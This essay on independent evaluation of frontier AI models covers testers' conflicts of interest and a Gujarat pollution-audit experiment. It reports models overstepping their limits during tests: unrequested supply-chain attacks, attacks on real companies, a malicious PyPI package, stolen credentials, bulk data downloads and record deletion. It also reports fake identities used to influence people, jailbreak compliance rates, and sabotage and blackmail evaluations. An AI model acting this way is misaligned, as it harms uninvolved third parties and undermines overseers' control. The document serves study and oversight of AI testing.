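The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. The government says the institute's funding is £66 million a year, which probably makes it the best-funded outside tester that publishes regularly. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. CAISI has much less money. In 2024 Congress allotted its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million.

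State institutes can employ people with security clearance and ask weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies whether a model's answer would help an attacker. A non-profit could hire a biologist, but it could not check her conclusions against classified files. Developers may also find it easier to share an unreleased model with a government than with a small non-profit.

This access let the British institute test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with the company's filters against hacking switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a simulation, the institute recorded how often the model went beyond its task and carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6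 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

Nobody had asked either model for such an attack, so the finding concerns propensity as well as ability. The comparison between the two models is stronger evidence than either figure alone, because the share of runs depends on how the institute built the scenario. The figures also describe the model without its filters, so they can't be used to predict how often a customer would see the same conduct. They are most relevant to OpenAI's own staff and anyone else who runs the model without those filters.

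The institute's tests can go wrong too. ComplexDiscovery reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models in a hacking exercise where it had deliberately allowed internet access. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real people who maintain open-source software. The attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. It published a technical report with the models' names, the number of incidents and when it detected them, and it committed to an independent review.

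CAISI needed no developer's consent for its best-known published test. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, with American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These figures may well be right, but the US government is not a neutral judge of DeepSeek, because it wants American companies to win. The Commerce Department promoted the results as a reason to prefer American AI.

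Governments also change their institutes' purpose. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, and the British one said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model before release, a limit that mattered after the Bletchley summit, when British access got off to a slow start (see section 2). By contrast, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes the EU's AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI, starting on 2 August 2026.

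Public bodies also rely on the other testers for some of their expertise. The AI Office pays METR for advice on assessing loss of control and also contracts with Transluce. The British institute helps fund METR, and Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists the UK government as a partner in judging models' hacking abilities. If the same few specialists advise the developer, the charity and the regulator, agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if each had formed its opinion separately.

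### For-profit firms

Commercial testers can raise money from investors as well as clients. Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the US, builds simulated computer networks and measures how well models can break into them. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and reported annual revenue in the millions. Vals AI, which measures how well models do the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Goodfire sells a less common service. It studies a model's internal computations, which can sometimes reveal what tests of the model's answers would miss. Anthropic is one of its investors.

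Firms are good at repeating demanding work quickly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that a typical assignment involves at least thousands of simulations on several models and takes about 48 to 72 hours. Few universities could complete even one such assignment. But that timeframe is far shorter than the 20 business days in the AEF-1 standard (see section 1). A firm that turns down a three-day job may lose it to another firm, so it has a commercial reason to accept deadlines that leave little time for checking.

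A tester's ownership can create a more direct conflict of interest. Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, also owns a research laboratory that tests models. Under Scale's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, companies could have a model tested once and choose whether to share the results with institutes around the world. Scale described this as a system in which governments help create the tests and "independent entities" carry them out.

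In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale is still a separate company, so it counts as an outside evaluator of Meta's models, but it is hard to call it independent. It has the opposite conflict of interest when it tests other companies' models, because a poor score for OpenAI or Google could help Meta, its largest shareholder. Those companies would also have to consider whether to send an unreleased model to a firm that a competitor nearly half owns.

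Apollo Research went from being a non-profit to a for-profit company in January 2026. It is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the owners' returns against a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explains that demand for its evaluations was growing and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. News reports sometimes still group it with the non-profits. It tests whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend, and by its own account it ran evaluations for all major developers in 2025.

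Apollo has also started to sell a product. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* page advertises Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Apollo said it would first seek customers among companies at the frontier of building or using such agents, and it evaluates the models of some of these companies. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a real benefit of having customers, which is that experience with them feeds back into its research. But a salesperson hoping for a contract with a developer would not welcome a damning report by colleagues on that developer's model.

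Apollo has tried to limit this risk by reserving two board seats, once the board is large enough, for "mission directors" who are independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He is unlikely to go easy on developers, but the board had three seats when Apollo announced the change, so the other two directors could outvote him.

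### When models under test broke into real companies

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real companies' systems during tests in environments that Irregular built. These cases are the best evidence so far of what can happen when an outside tester makes a mistake, and of how little anyone outside the industry can find out afterwards.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet. Irregular had also given one fictional target a name that matched a real company's web domain. When Claude could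 not reach the simulated target, it found the real company and attacked that instead.

In another exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers install Python software from. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details it obtained there to get further into the company's systems.

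A partial count is possible from the developers' accounts and from reports in The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*), CyberScoop and Engadget (*Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*).

| Developer | Models | What is publicly known | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 | Four incidents in seven test runs, between January and July | Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July and the fourth later |
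| Meta | Not named | One company breached | Meta disclosed it by early August |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | A similar breach | OpenAI acknowledged it |
| Google | A Gemini model, not the latest | Systems of three companies entered in May | Google confirmed it to The Wall Street Journal in September |

Such failures were rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says the failures usually happen late in a run, after hundreds of steps. But at these rates, a firm that runs thousands of simulations for every model should expect a failure eventually. None of the companies involved caught the problem while it was happening, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed it either.

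#### Who answered for the breaches

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that the developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. Anthropic did too, but also listed its own failures, including not checking the internet connections beforehand and not reading the records closely enough. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It stopped its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble and set out to notify the affected organisations. It later signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

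Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Google had made sure the three companies knew about the incidents and had worked with its testing partner to change the procedures, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google did not think the incidents were worth disclosing to the public because it believed they had caused no harm, and it did not change its mind after the other developers made their disclosures over the summer.

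In Irregular's first public response, on the day of Anthropic's disclosure, a spokesperson told Axios that the firm's own investigation was continuing and praised Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). In a later report, Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the company name and promised clearer documentation, more manual review and a public paper on good practice, but did not say how many incidents there had been. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because it gave no dates, didn't name the people responsible for the fixes and offered no way to check them.

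Parts of Irregular's report are also difficult to reconcile with what its customers said. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's cases became public only afterwards. There may be innocent explanations for both, such as different ideas of what counts as a scenario, but outsiders cannot tell because Irregular has not provided a count or a timeline.

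The British institute's report on its own 19 unsanctioned actions included much of the information that Irregular left out, although the institute's incidents were less serious. Legal form probably explains part of the difference. A public body answers to ministers and Parliament, and the institute had no paying customers whose secrets it had to protect. Irregular's contracts may well have prevented it from saying more. If so, the developers could have waived those restrictions.

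#### The tester's mistake and the model's

After a longer study of the incidents, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its models had shown "biased reasoning", reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. It withdrew its July judgement, which had blamed the test environment and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models.

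The researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, though Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world.

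In July Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. According to the later assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misconduct this severe. Irregular's error therefore exposed a fault in the models that the planned tests had missed. This does not excuse the error, because the companies attacked had not agreed to help with anyone's research. But it weakens Google's argument for staying silent. If a wrong setting had been the only cause, fixing it might have been enough. Once the models might also be at fault, other developers and the public had good reason to want details.

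The remedies also have drawbacks. According to Semafor, Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. This makes another breach much less likely, but Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. That is sensible after what happened, but it may favour well-funded firms over charities and university groups, which are less able to pay for secure infrastructure.

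### Two hard cases

METR relies on free use of companies' models (see section 1) for evaluations, research and engineering. Suppose a smaller charity receives $3 million a year in donations, and Heron's maker gives it free use of the model worth $2 million at public prices. The charity then reports that Heron helps criminals, and the company ends the arrangement. The staff still have their salaries, but running the same tests next year would cost the charity two thirds of its donations.

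How much the credits resemble a donation depends on what the charity uses them for. If they only pay for tests of Heron, the company is covering a cost that its own product creates. If the charity also uses Heron to write its software and analyse its data, the credits support the whole organisation and are much more like a donation. METR uses its credits for both testing and general work. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably buy much of this computing if it had to, while the smaller charity could not. Donations solve only part of the problem, because neither organisation could buy access to a model that the company has not released.

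Irregular works with at least four developers, and nothing it has published suggests that one of them dominates its revenue. Having many clients clearly makes a firm less vulnerable to losing one. A firm with ten equal clients loses 10 per cent of its income if one leaves in anger, whereas a firm that earns 60 per cent of its income from one client may not survive that client's departure.

But the measure assumes that the other nine clients do not react. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and all of them would prefer a tester that keeps their failures private, so a firm that embarrassed one could worry the rest. Irregular's conduct after the breaches fits this concern but does not prove it. It held back its report until its customers had spoken, "out of respect for their respective processes". Some delay was justified, since the affected companies needed time to secure their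 systems. A rule that testers must publish the number and dates of such breaches within, say, 30 days would have given them that time without making Irregular choose between its customers and the public.

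## Do the commitments leave too much to the companies? The argument premise by premise

The complaint that voluntary commitments leave too much to the companies is an argument in several steps, and its critics attack different ones. It has five premises:

1. Under the commitments, the developer controls who tests its model, what they test and what they publish.
2. The developer gains from a favourable result.
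3. An interest of this kind distorts results, even when nobody commits fraud.
4. Outsiders find problems that insiders miss or leave unsaid.
5. No other check makes up for the distortion.

Premises 1 to 3 would not be enough to support the conclusion that the commitments rely too heavily on the companies. Companies' results could be biased, but outsiders might do no better, or lawsuits, bad publicity and competitors might already correct the bias.

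### Who controls the test

The commitments mostly do not specify who picks the tester or sets the scope, which in practice leaves both to the company (see section 2). A defender can point out that companies sometimes give up some of this control, as four did for METR's Frontier Risk Report. Anyone with an account can also test a model that is already on sale.

But the commitments allow a company that gave generous access this year to refuse it next year. An evaluator who will need access again has a reason to keep this in mind when she writes her report. Premise 1 is therefore true of what the commitments allow, though not of how every company behaves.

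Security also gives developers a good reason to keep some control. An unreleased model is valuable to thieves, and a report that explains how to get instructions for a biological weapon out of it could help a terrorist. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that this concern is real. It justifies checking an evaluator's computers and removing dangerous details from her report, but it does not justify Heron's maker letting her test for ransomware while forbidding her to test for fraud.

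### What a company gains from a clean result

A clean result lets a company launch on schedule, reassures its customers and gives governments less reason to intervene. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) base their advice to regulators on the assumption that developers' incentives do not align with the public interest.

One objection is that companies also gain from finding faults. If Heron's own red team discovers that a safeguard fails, the engineers can fix it before a criminal or a journalist notices. This is true and helps explain why developers test their models at all, but it doesn't give them a reason to publish the faults they find. Heron's maker would do best to test the model harshly in private and publish only the results of a gentler test.

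Companies have nevertheless published findings that count against them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against their developers' intentions. Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside it. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its first, more flattering explanation of why its models had broken into real companies (see section 3).

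These examples are evidence against a cynical version of premise 2, in which companies hide everything that might embarrass them. They are weaker evidence that self-reporting works in general, because outsiders see only the findings a company chooses to release. Google, for example, kept its model's break-ins private for months.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from a field experiment on factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same factory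 for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if the factories lost control over their auditors. They worked with the state regulator for two years and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

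- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a central pool. Factories under the old rules reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, which was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples properly.
- **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
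- **Accuracy bonus.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To see how honest the old system was, the researchers also had the colleges re-check some factories under the old rules. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these factories as within the legal limit. The colleges found 59 per cent of them over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit:

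| Particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a factory complied. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors still reported far more factories just under the limit than the re-checks did, so some false reporting continued.

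Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. Most of the fall came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This matches how the regulator used its harshest measures, such as cutting off a factory's electricity. It seldom imposed them on factories slightly over the limit, but it used them against most of those more than ten times over. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought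 benefits of $7,300. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015.

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four parts contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. But the auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without re-checks would let auditors keep the extra money and carry on as before, while random assignment at the old price would leave them unable to afford the work.

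### Bias without fraud

Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently committed fraud by reporting readings they had never taken. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a client's control distorts results, but weaker evidence about testers who are trying to be honest.

Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest accounting firms, is the usual example from finance. It audited the energy company Enron, which paid it about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting and other services in 2000. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. The case is less conclusive than people often assume, because the prosecution concerned the documents rather than the quality of the audits, and a single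 case cannot show what an auditor with smaller fees would have done.

Credit ratings provide better evidence about honest bias. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Both results could occur without anyone lying, but neither study was an experiment, so something other than money could explain part of the difference.

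Bazerman and colleagues, whose work the Gujarat researchers also discuss, suggest that even honest auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

A company can get a biased result even from unbiased testers. Suppose five firms each send Heron the same 500 requests for ransomware. They differ in their skill at elicitation, so they obtain usable code in 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 per cent of cases. Heron's maker hires the firm with the 2 per cent result to test the next version, perhaps because its staff were pleasant to work with. The public will then read an honest report that understates the danger, even if nobody intended this.

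### What carries over to AI testing

Commercial AI testing closely resembles the audits in Gujarat, because the company being examined chooses and pays the tester and receives the report. Part of the problem in Gujarat was that prices were too low for auditors to do the work properly, and short deadlines could have the same effect on AI evaluators. Gujarat's formal safeguards also failed, which is a reason not to rely on certificates and rotation alone.

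Re-checks would be easier in AI than in factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an auditor and a re-checker can get different readings even when both are honest. An AI developer can keep a checkpoint unchanged and let a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same model.

Other differences make the experiment a less reliable guide:

- **The measurement.** Gujarat's auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants with standard equipment and compared them with legal limits. AI evaluators do not agree on how to measure most dangerous abilities, so a low score can reflect a weak test as easily as a biased tester.
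- **The consequences.** The dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. Truthful reports about an AI model may change little if nobody has to act on them.
- **The number of testers.** Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the experiment each year, and any of them could audit a textile factory. An evaluator who is good at testing for biological weapons may know nothing about hacking, so a random draw would have to stay within each speciality.
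- **The form of dependence.** A central pool of money would not make much difference to METR, which depends on developers for access and not for pay.

Duflo and colleagues say that their results may not apply to other sectors. They suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit frontier developers. They also say that reputation should matter more in markets with few auditors, but that American experience shows reputation is not enough without a regulator.

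Premise 3 is therefore well supported for auditors in general, but for AI it is a reasonable inference that nobody has tested directly. To test it, researchers could randomly assign evaluators to models, compare their reports with those of evaluators chosen by the developers, and have a third team repeat a sample of the evaluations from each group.

### What outsiders add

Developers have the best access to their models, the most practice in eliciting the models' abilities and usually the best security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on Microsoft's tests of more than 100 of its own products, experience that few outsiders could match. Schuett and colleagues distrust developers' incentives, but they also assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators lack expertise and information. If insiders are better testers,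 bringing in outsiders could look like a waste of effort.

Outsiders have still found important problems, such as o3's invented actions and the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system (see section 3), so insiders leave some problems undiscovered or undisclosed. Measuring how often this happens would require comparing an inside and an outside team with the same time and access.

Insiders may also see a problem and say too little about it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that an internal team may never recommend a step as drastic as blocking a release, because that would conflict with its interests. An external team is more likely to do so but often lacks the power to stop the release. The paper examines six red-teaming exercises up to 2023, on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found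 problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against release. This fits the argument about conflicting interests, but in some cases fixing the problem may have been the right response.

#### Too few outsiders, and too friendly

Another objection to premise 4 is that there are not enough competent outsiders. A rough calculation suggests that this limits outside testing but does not rule it out. If sixteen companies each made four major releases a year, and a team of five spent 20 business days on each, the work would take 6,400 person-days a year, or about 29 full-time testers. If every release needed separate teams for five kinds of risk, the number would be about 145. Today's non-profits are too small to do all this, but 145 specialists would be a small group compared with the workforce of a frontier developer.

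The outsiders may also become too close to the companies they test. They depend on the companies for access, and some may hope to work there. A captured evaluator can be worse than none, because her name makes a weak test look trustworthy. But Gujarat's audit firms were heavily captured, and they reported much more truthfully when someone other than the companies they audited chose and paid them. The danger of capture is therefore a better reason to change the terms on which outsiders work than to return the whole task to the developer, whose interest in the result is even stronger.

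### Lawsuits, reputation and rivals

Premise 5 would be false if something else, such as lawsuits or lost customers, already punished companies for bad testing. A developer that relies on a careless test and releases a dangerous model could lose far more money than a careful test would have cost.

How well this works depends on how much of the harm the company has to pay for. Suppose Heron 2 has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $1.1 billion of damage, and another month of testing would find it half the time. The extra month would prevent an expected $27.5 million of damage. The delay would cost the company less than that, $20 million in profit, so the testing would be worth doing. But if the company would bear only $100 million of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, the extra month would save it an expected $2.5 million, and it would do better to launch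 now.

If courts could make the company pay for all the harm its model caused, it would have good reason to do the extra test. But it may be impossible to prove that one chatbot caused a particular crime, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company owns. The threat of a damaged reputation has a similar weakness, because it depends on people finding out. Andersen lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies within a year of Enron's collapse, but that was too late to help Enron's investors and employees.

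#### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival companies are a more promising check because they have the skill and the computing power, and they do not depend on each other for income. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both switched off some filters that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their results on the same day in August.

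*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude played users and set up unusual situations, starting from 250 instructions. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model, plus 250 longer ones, and another copy of Claude scored the results. The researchers also used hand-built scenarios in which a model could choose to blackmail someone, and tasks that measured whether it could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. OpenAI (2025) reports that it ran tests in four areas, including scheming and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

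| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Better results | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better in most tests | Both models were good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, and every model except o3 was to some degree too eager to agree with users | Both models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70 per cent of questions in tests of factual accuracy |
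| A known weakness of the tests | Software built for Claude put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage | Some attacks came from earlier work against OpenAI's own models |

Each company reported serious faults in the other's models. Anthropic's testers got GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 to help with plans for terrorist attacks and recipes for improvised bombs, usually by asking directly, although they had added instructions that encouraged the models to cooperate. Anthropic also rated o3 above its own models on several measures and said that Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults as the GPT models.

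The exercise also shows how much a tester's tools matter. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of all conversations, almost certainly because Anthropic's software presented the tools in an unfamiliar format. Anthropic had to leave out o3-pro because the software could not run that model, and it could not use tests that require a model's private reasoning. Developers therefore have an advantage in elicitation over even a very capable outsider. Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons.

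It is less clear how much the companies learned. OpenAI wrote that it had already found similar strengths in its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. If so, outsiders benefited most, because they could now read about faults that OpenAI was already working on. That supports premise 4's claim about what insiders leave unsaid more than its claim about what they miss.

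The exercise has several gaps as a substitute for independent testing. All the models were already public, so the results could not affect a decision to release them. The exercise did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched before the reports appeared. Participation was voluntary, and either company could refuse next time. Rivals also have conflicting interests. A company may want to make a competitor look bad, but it also has reason to be lenient, because the competitor will test its models in return and both lose if the public demands stricter regulation. Bowman and colleagues expect exercises like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They think publishing test materials for others to use may be easier to do on a large scale.

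Premise 5 is therefore too strong if it means that other checks achieve nothing. Lawsuits, publicity and rivals each correct some of the bias, but none reliably gives the public an outside opinion before a model is released.

### When the test itself is vague

Some critics think red-teaming is too poorly defined for it to matter much who does the testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* is the fullest statement of this view. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers into four broad methods, all called red-teaming, which ranged from people typing prompts by hand to attacks on the training process. The papers differed on what an attacker could do, and most dealt with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, rather than harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private data.

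The six real exercises were just as varied. Some teams worked for months, while members of the public had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Under that time pressure, some testers kept attacking the same weak spot because it gave quick results, so harder problems may have been ignored. Only three exercises led to published, specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. The paper concludes that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk "verge[s] on security theater". It does not call the practice useless, and in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

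*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the related complaint that AI red teams concentrate on technical weaknesses in the model, although red-teaming began in military war games as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole plan. In section 1, the business edition of Heron ran without its safeguard. A red team that attacked only the public chatbot would have missed this, no matter who employed the team.

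These critics are right that changing the tester does not make a vague test precise. In Gujarat, the re-checks could expose false readings only because everyone knew what to measure and where the limit was. If the regulator had asked auditors to report whether a factory was "reasonably clean", random assignment would probably have achieved much less.

But vagueness partly results from the company's control. A developer that writes the instructions has little reason to define failure precisely, because nobody can prove a vague claim wrong. An evaluator who sets her own scope can answer the questions the paper lists (see section 1) before she starts. Independence does not guarantee that she will do this well, and the methods are still immature for everyone. Feffer and colleagues suggest combining internal and external testers, with some way to make the company disclose what the testers recommended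 and how it responded.

### Judging the model and running the tests

The argument can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that companies should not be the only judges of their models, and that someone else should be able to test the important claims and tell the public what they found. The strong conclusion is that companies should not run the tests at all.

The formula in section 1 helps separate them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Heron has a particular dangerous weakness. If it does, the company's own team would find it eight times in ten, and an outside evaluator, who knows the model less well, would find it five times in ten. The table gives the chance that the weakness exists after reports of no problem, first if the company discloses everything it finds and then if it discloses only half of it.

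| Who reports no problem | The company discloses everything | The company discloses half |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | 17% | 38% |
| The outsider alone | 33% | 33% |
| Both | 9% | 23% |

Replacing the company's tests with the outsider's leaves the public less informed if the company is candid, and slightly better informed if it hides half of what it finds. In both cases, the two reports together are better than either alone. The figures assume that the two teams do not overlook the same things. An outsider who repeats the company's tests would add less, but could still reveal what the company had withheld.

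The five premises therefore support the weak conclusion. They would support it even if premise 3 were only partly true of AI, because a second opinion is useful whenever the first might be incomplete. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites a survey in which 98 per cent of respondents agreed that laboratories building the most advanced AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

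The strong conclusion needs a further premise, that company testing does more harm than good. It might, if governments saw a polished internal report and decided that outside tests were unnecessary. But developers need to test models throughout training, often long before an outsider could take part, and a ban on company testing would remove the people most likely to find a fault while it is still easy to fix. The Gujarat experiment doesn't support a ban either. Factories there could no longer choose and pay the auditor who reported to the regulator, but they could still measure their own emissions as often as they liked.

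None of the commitments in section 2 guarantees even what the weak conclusion asks for, because none gives an outsider the right to publish.

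## What makes an evaluator independent

A developer can steer an outside evaluator's result without asking for a false statement. It can use money, its choice of evaluator, the scope of the test, personal ties such as shares and job offers, or control over publication. Each of these needs its own rule, because a developer that has given up four of them can still steer the result through the fifth.

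### Pay

The crudest way to compromise an evaluator's independence is to pay for the result, for instance by promising a bonus if Heron passes. OpenAI (2025), in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, states that its payments never depend on an assessment's results. It offers all its outside assessors either direct payment or help with the cost of using its models, and some decline.

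This rule is necessary but leaves a large gap, because Heron's maker could pay an evaluator in full for a damning report and hire another the next year. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that audit firms also avoid depending on any single client for a material share of their revenue. In other fields, the usual threshold is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A firm whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least ten of them to stay within 10 per cent and seven to stay within 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, because there are so few frontier developers that a firm testing only their models might never find that many clients.

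The length of the contract matters too. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Its signatories want funding arrangements that let evaluators be confident of their income even after unflattering findings. A three-year contract at a fixed fee would help provide this, as long as Heron's maker could cancel it only for something like a security breach.

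### Choosing the evaluator and the test

A developer that can choose among several honest firms can pick the one whose methods find the fewest problems (see section 4). It can also accept a good firm but reject its toughest staff. Some vetting is reasonable, since an evaluator may see trade secrets. A rule could let the evaluator name its own team, allow the developer to object only on stated grounds such as security, and require the evaluator to publish how many people the developer rejected. A stricter rule would not let the developer choose the firm, just as factories in the Gujarat experiment could not choose their auditors.

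Control over scope is harder to notice, because a narrow test can produce an accurate report. OpenAI describes three kinds of outside assessment, which leave the outsider with very different amounts of freedom:

- In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to early checkpoints. Teams working on hacking and biology tested models with and without safeguards, and several others could read the models' written reasoning.
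- In methodology reviews, outsiders comment on tests that OpenAI runs. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to criticise its method. It changed parts of the method, and it published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions.
- In expert probing, specialists try out their own scenarios and fill in surveys. Biologists, for example, scored how much ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 would help a novice.

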